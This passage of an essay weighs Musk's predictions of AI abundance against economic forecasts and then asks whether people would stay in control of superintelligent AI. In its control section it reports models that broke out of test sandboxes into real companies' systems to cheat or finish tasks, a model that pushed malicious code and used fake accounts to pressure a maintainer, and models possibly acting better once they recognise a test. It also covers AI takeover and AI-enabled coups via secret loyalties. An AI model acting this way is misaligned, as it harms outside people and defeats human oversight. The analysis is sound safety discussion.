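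Official statistics also miss some of the benefit, because a free chatbot adds almost nothing to GDP. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, or about $97 billion a year for all users, which is 0.3% of GDP. An omission of this size could hide a modest improvement in living standards, but not explosive growth.

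### The forecasts side by side

Economists disagree about AI's effect on growth by a factor of several hundred. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu published one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would take over by the average saving on each:

4.6% of tasks × 14.4% saving = 0.66%

The result is the total productivity gain over ten years. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because Acemoglu took the list of tasks from a study of what GPT-4-era chatbots could help with. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) used the same formula with other published estimates and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

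Later forecasts mostly fall between those two or a little above. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published one in September 2025. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published estimates for the G7 economies the same year, and the IMF published a range for the world in January 2026. In 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also considered a scenario in which superintelligence takes over, but in its more ordinary scenario AI adds a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. The table compares these forecasts with the explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible.

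| Forecast | Growth AI adds each year | Extra output after ten years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | 0.7% | AI profitably does 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton | About 0.15 points | 1.5% | Adoption is gradual and the boost peaks in the early 2030s |
| IMF, for the world | 0.1 to 0.8 points | 1 to 8% | The result depends on how fast countries adopt AI and how well they prepare |
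| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points | 7% | AI profitably does many more tasks |
| OECD, for the US and Britain | 0.4 to 1.3 points | 4 to 14% | At the top of the range, AI spreads quickly and gains new abilities |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About 27 points | About 900% | AI can replace nearly all human labour |

At the OECD's highest figure, the economy would be 14% larger after a decade. Paying every American $100,000 a year by 2036 would require it to grow by about 14% every year.

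Most of the gap comes from assumptions about how completely machines can replace people. If AI took over half of all tasks, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 7.2% instead of 0.66%. Even if it took over every task, the gain would be only 14.4%, because the formula treats each saving as happening once. It leaves out the possibility that machines could build more machines, which produces explosive growth in the other models. Measuring today's savings more precisely can't settle the disagreement, because the disagreement is about tasks that machines can't do yet.

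Even forecasts that assume rapid AI progress fall short of the abundance Musk predicts. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records about the American economy. Each group typically forecast growth of about 2.5% a year. When asked to imagine rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks, experts still expected growth of no more than about 4% a year by mid-century, though they thought the share of adults in the labour force would fall to about 55%. Economists disagreed more about AI's effect on the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

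People who expect explosive growth can fairly object that economists may simply be extending past trends, since they have never observed an economy in which machines do nearly everything. But that lack of precedent should also make those who expect explosive growth cautious about their own forecasts.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI has improved much faster than productivity statistics might suggest. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

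However, mathematics and software suit AI unusually well. A program can check a proof or run a test in seconds, so AI can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that work. Builders can't test thousands of houses this way. These gains show that machines can do very difficult mental work, which many sceptics doubted, but they provide little evidence of how soon robots will fit kitchens.

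Faster progress in AI research could still bring better robots sooner. The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI's abilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

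Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI may have to do more and more of the research just to keep progress steady. The laboratory may also have changed in the few weeks between the two statements, though that is a short time. For now the October report deserves more weight, because it contains measurements and Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't. But it describes only one company, and whether an index rises steadily depends partly on how the company built it.

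### Signs to watch

William Nordhaus suggested tests like these in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), including faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for capital. Most of his tests showed no sign that explosive growth was approaching. The thresholds below are rough judgements. They use several years of data because single figures are unreliable. For example, the Bureau of Economic Analysis first put third-quarter growth at 3.4% and raised it to 4.3% less than a month later.

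| Measure | Latest figure | Would favour abundance | Would favour lasting bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| American output per hour | Up 2.1% in a year | Growth above 5% a year for three years | Growth below 3% a year until 2032 |
| World output | Growing about 3% a year | Growth above 6% a year for three years | Growth of 2 to 4% a year until 2032 |
| Prices of manufactured goods | Up 0.8% in a year | A fall of 5% a year after inflation, along with housing and care | The same fall, but without housing and care |
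| Housing costs | Up 3.3% in a year | A fall of 2% a year after inflation for five years | A rise at least as fast as other prices |
| Prices of medical services | Up 2.9% in a year | A fall of 2% a year after inflation for five years | A rise at least as fast as other prices |
| American labour share | 52.8% | Below 45%, with rapid growth | Above 50%, even as AI spreads |

Cheap manufactured goods would be weak evidence for Musk's prediction, because sceptics expect them too. Housing and care are better tests, since sceptics expect them to stay expensive. American output per hour has grown by about 3% a year in its best decades since the Second World War, so three years of 5% growth would be a clear break with the past, though still far from explosive growth.

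Interest rates could be an earlier sign of very fast growth. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argues that people save less when they expect to be much richer soon, which should push rates up. Long-term American rates were around 2% after inflation in 2025. A lasting rise above 5% would suggest that investors expected such growth, though heavy government borrowing could also raise rates.

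The labour share can fall a long way without abundance, so it should be read alongside productivity growth. The share fell by 1.6% (not percentage points) in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). If it kept falling at that rate for ten years while productivity kept growing by 2.1% a year, it would drop to just below 45%. An hour of work would then produce 23% more than now, but workers would get only 5% more for it, while owners of capital would get 44% more.

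## Whether people would stay in control of superintelligent machines

The abundance Musk predicts would reach ordinary people only if the machines, or whoever commands them, kept serving people. Statistics on output and wages can't show who decides what the machines make. In July 2026 Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist that the most likely outcome was "an age of amazing abundance", and suggested checking in 2036. Less than a minute later he said people were unlikely to be in control by then, according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

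By his own forecast, then, the high income would come from machines that nobody could order to provide it. That is possible. A cat has no control over its owner and usually eats well. (Its owner has usually had it neutered, too.)

### Musk's own odds

In November 2023 Musk told Rishi Sunak that AI would probably do good, but he compared it to a magic genie because stories about wish-granting genies usually end badly, as Taylor reported. The harm in such stories often comes from granting a wish exactly as stated, rather than from malice. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, so his food turned to gold too.

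In May 2024, Musk gave his benign scenario an 80% chance and said of the alternative that "all bets are off", according to Fox Business. That October, at an investment conference in Riyadh, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%, which fits the earlier figure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). By July 2025, he was saying that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would want to be there to see it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

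In 2026, Beddoes again asked Musk about the 10 to 20% risk. He said only that it was "not zero". She asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had that chance of blowing up. "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," he replied. By comparison, when NASA hired SpaceX to fly astronauts, it required the chance of losing a crew to be no more than 1 in 270.

According to 钛媒体's translation of the Isaacson interview released in October 2026, Musk asked how people could give orders to an AI thousands or even a million times more intelligent than they are. He thought such an AI would probably have no interest in ruling people and would leave them alone, as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle. Kalaycı (2026) quotes him in *Musk* as doubting that even the rich would control AI. He expected it to control itself, though emotionally he would like people to keep control for good.

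The comparison with chimpanzees is less reassuring than Musk suggests. People never set out to exterminate chimpanzees and, as Musk pointed out to Patel in February, have even created protected areas for them. But the chimpanzee population has fallen from perhaps a million or more in 1900 to probably fewer than 300,000 now, largely because people cleared their forests and hunted them. The comparison also omits an advantage that people have over chimpanzees, who had no part in making humans. AI developers can design their models, choose what to teach them and inspect their inner workings for signs of trouble, though not yet well.

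### An AI that finds people interesting

Since Musk expects control to fail, his safeguard is to give AI the right values first. When he launched xAI in 2023, he proposed an AI that would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He preferred this to programming in a morality, because somebody would have to choose whose. He gave Patel a fuller version of the argument in February 2026:

1. An AI built to understand the universe has to be curious about everything in it.
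2. Humanity is more interesting than rocks, so the AI would want to see how it develops.
3. Eliminating people would yield only a tiny number of extra robots, and the AI would lose whatever it could have learned from them.
4. So it would keep people and help them to spread.

Musk wants AI to seek truth so that it stays sane. He fears that if developers make an AI hold contradictory beliefs, this could drive it to do terrible things. His example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the crew to a monolith and to keep them from learning what it was, so by Musk's account it decided to deliver them dead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, draws a different lesson, that HAL followed its orders literally instead of doing what people wanted. A genie that grants wishes literally has the same problem, and making it more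 truthful would not make it safer.

Critics mainly object that an AI could be curious about people without caring about them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander observed that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might keep people happy until it had learned how happy people behave, and then try something else, as researchers have done with colonies of contented rats. Zvi notes that if an AI wants to know where humanity is going, the easiest answer for it to check is that humanity has no future.

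Truth-seeking also doesn't guarantee concern for people. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries. Musk replied that they were stuck in systems they couldn't escape, and mentioned Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer whom the Nazis arrested in 1944. But von Braun went on building V-2 rockets for them, in a programme that used concentration camp prisoners as slave labour. He had to be truthful about engineering for the rockets to work, but they could work even if he ignored what was happening to the prisoners.

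Musk makes a stronger argument when he says that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's output, so an AI with industry in space could leave the whole planet alone and lose almost nothing. But that matters only if the AI cares about people at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, answered in 2024 that a man with $170 billion won't give a stranger $77 just because it is an equally tiny share of his fortune.

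But a superintelligent AI might need to care about people only slightly, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued. On Musk's figures, that could even be enough for it to provide the high income, because giving everyone alive $200,000 a year would take about one part in 70,000 of an economy a million times larger than today's. The dangerous period would come earlier, while robots and people still needed the same land and electricity.

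Even if curiosity were the right aim, developers might not be able to train it into an AI. Alexander imagines that Musk rewards an AI whenever it does something that looks curious. The AI finds lost Mayan cities, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test. It may have learned curiosity as people understand it, or it may want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to get if the solar system were empty. Both aims would earn the same rewards in training, so passing the tests wouldn't show which one the AI had learned.

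xAI has already had a small failure of this kind with its chatbot, Grok. In 2025 the company told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares discuss the episode in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, and report Musk's own diagnosis that Grok was "too eager to please and be manipulated". A chatbot that misbehaves after a poorly chosen instruction is a long way from a superintelligence with the wrong aims. Still, Musk had asked for truth and got something else.

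Musk accepts that his plan may fail. "These things are only probabilities," he told Patel, adding that trying was better than not trying. He also wants "debuggers" that could trace a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin inside the model, and he praised Anthropic's work on this. These tools are the more promising half of his plan because they would be useful whatever aim a developer chose.

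For now, Alexander would prefer AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and later order it to stop, whereas an AI that put curiosity first might not stop for anyone. But obedience adds a different danger, because an obedient superintelligence would also obey a tyrant.

### Machines with aims of their own

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence would probably end up with aims its makers never intended. Training can make an AI act well in the situations it meets during training, but a superintelligence would create new situations, where that behavior might not carry over. Almost any aim would be easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and with no people around who might switch the machine off. Output could then be as high as Musk predicts, but the robots would be serving the superintelligence's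 aims instead of making things people need, such as houses.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied that the book offers parables and analogies where it should offer evidence. (Erdil and Besiroglu also wrote the study of explosive growth, and all three founded a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest too.) A good case for optimism starts from how AI has developed so far. Models learn from human writing, and they usually understand what people mean and do it. Companies release new models every few months, so they can find a fault in one and correct it in the next. If that continues, people will face smaller versions of the problem and learn to deal with them before anybody builds a superintelligence.

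In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models did this to cheat on a test, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounted in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

At the end of that month, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. It later disclosed a fourth. The models' task was to break into a fictional computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set up the test wrongly and they did have access. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their targets were real and had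 pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

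It then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic and the institute both tested the models without the safeguards against hacking that the public versions have.

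Newer models did better, but it is unclear why. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic as writing that only the most recent model in its incidents had recognised that a target was real and stopped without prompting. Anthropic also warned against reading much into three isolated cases. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The replays alone can't show whether these models had become more careful or had learned to recognise tests.

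These incidents are poor evidence that a superintelligence would aim to replace humanity. The models were pursuing assigned tasks using methods nobody had approved, and they showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake. People also found out what had happened. But the institute's replays are evidence against Musk's safeguard in particular, because the model attacked even though it could truthfully report that an attack would do harm.

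The incidents also show how a low failure rate could still produce many failures. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, according to TechSpot, or about one in every 23,500 that it reviewed. If a billion robots each did one job a day and failed at that rate, there would be about 43,000 failures a day. A robot laying a table should fail much less often than a model asked to hack a computer, but a single failure by a superintelligence might be enough for people to lose control of it.

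People can learn from small failures only if they notice them. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing past records, and it agreed to let the research group METR examine transcripts and interview its staff. METR can do that because people can still follow what the models did. They might not be able to follow what a system a million times more intelligent than they are did, and such a system could have reasons to hide its mistakes.

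Musk responds to such worries by saying that nobody can stop AI. He told Beddoes that he couldn't stop it if he wanted to, and that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". He did try in 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but he launched xAI later that year. Rob Bensinger, whom Zvi quotes, objects that people could choose an international ban on developing superintelligence. A ban would be hard to agree on and enforce, but the chances of a good outcome still depend partly on how fast companies like Musk's choose to develop AI.

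### A few people in command

If the machines do exactly as they are told, the abundance would depend on who gives the orders. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, an order that robot soldiers built to obey one man would have carried out. The coup collapsed within three days.

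*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that armies and ministries later bought. Either of them could then control a highly productive economy and decide how much of its wealth to share. Taxes and public shareholdings would not protect everyone else, because nobody would be able to enforce them against him.

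Competition is the best safeguard so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released new models within about a month of each other in the summer of 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so none of them had a monopoly. But the faster AI and robots improve, the more a small lead matters. A country six months ahead of its rival would have 19% more robots if the number doubles every two years, but 64 times as many if it doubles every month.

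Musk proposes using the competition between the leading AI companies by having them hold a call every few weeks and give their rivals a week or two to test each new model before its release. The government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem that others had reported. Kalaycı reports that Musk gave Isaacson an example in which a rival found a way to make a nuclear bomb with the model, and the company would fix it first.

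Rivals would have the skill and the motive to find that kind of fault. But a company that wanted power could keep its best model to itself, and a review before release would not cover it. A week of testing might also miss a secret loyalty. The companies would also have to be willing to talk to each other. In July Musk said he would put aside his differences with Sam Altman "for the good of the world". But in the interview with Isaacson, recorded less than three weeks later, he said that relations with Altman were too bad for them to talk, according to 钛媒体.

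If Musk is right that AI will control itself, no small group will command it for long. That would remove the danger of a tyrant but bring back the danger of machines with their own aims. 虎嗅网 reports that Musk keeps his voting power in SpaceX and Tesla to protect long-term projects, including robots, from investors who want quick profits. That reason fits awkwardly with his view that AI will control itself. As long as shareholder votes decide what the machines do, he will be one of the few people in command.

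### People nobody needs

People could also lose influence without a coup or a machine rebellion. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could do all the work, companies and governments would depend on people less.

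People could lose control gradually, without any single step looking like a surrender. A company that lets AI make its decisions outcompetes one that waits for a human manager, and a ministry that drafts its rules with AI gets more done. After a while the managers and officials approve proposals they no longer understand. Economic and political losses also reinforce each other. As wages shrink, people have less money to influence politics, and the companies that gain the money can lobby for rules that speed up the change.

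In their 2025 essay series "The Intelligence Curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a closely related danger. They take the idea from the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live on oil or mineral revenue to neglect their people. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after it found oil in the 1990s, yet most of its people stayed poor. Its rulers got their money from oil and didn't much need an educated, healthy workforce. Drago and Laine fear that AI could put every government and large company in the same position.

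People gained some of their rights because governments needed them. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, after a war in which it had needed millions of them to fight and make shells. A government with robot soldiers and robot factories would not face this pressure to grant rights.

Retired Americans are a good counterexample. They do little paid work and no fighting, yet politicians hardly dare to touch their Social Security, because they vote. Norway is another. It was already a well-run democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put the money into a fund for the public. Institutions that are strong before the wealth arrives can evidently survive it. Drago and Laine draw a similar lesson. They want to strengthen democracy and spread AI that makes ordinary people more useful instead of replacing them.

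Neither example goes as far as Musk's prediction. Pensioners have children who work and pay taxes, and most Norwegians still have jobs. Elections also depend on clerks, judges and soldiers to carry out the results, and so far all of them have been people. No country has yet tried to remain a democracy while needing almost nobody's work. Anyone who wants a legal claim on what the machines produce would therefore do well to get it while strikes can still disrupt production.
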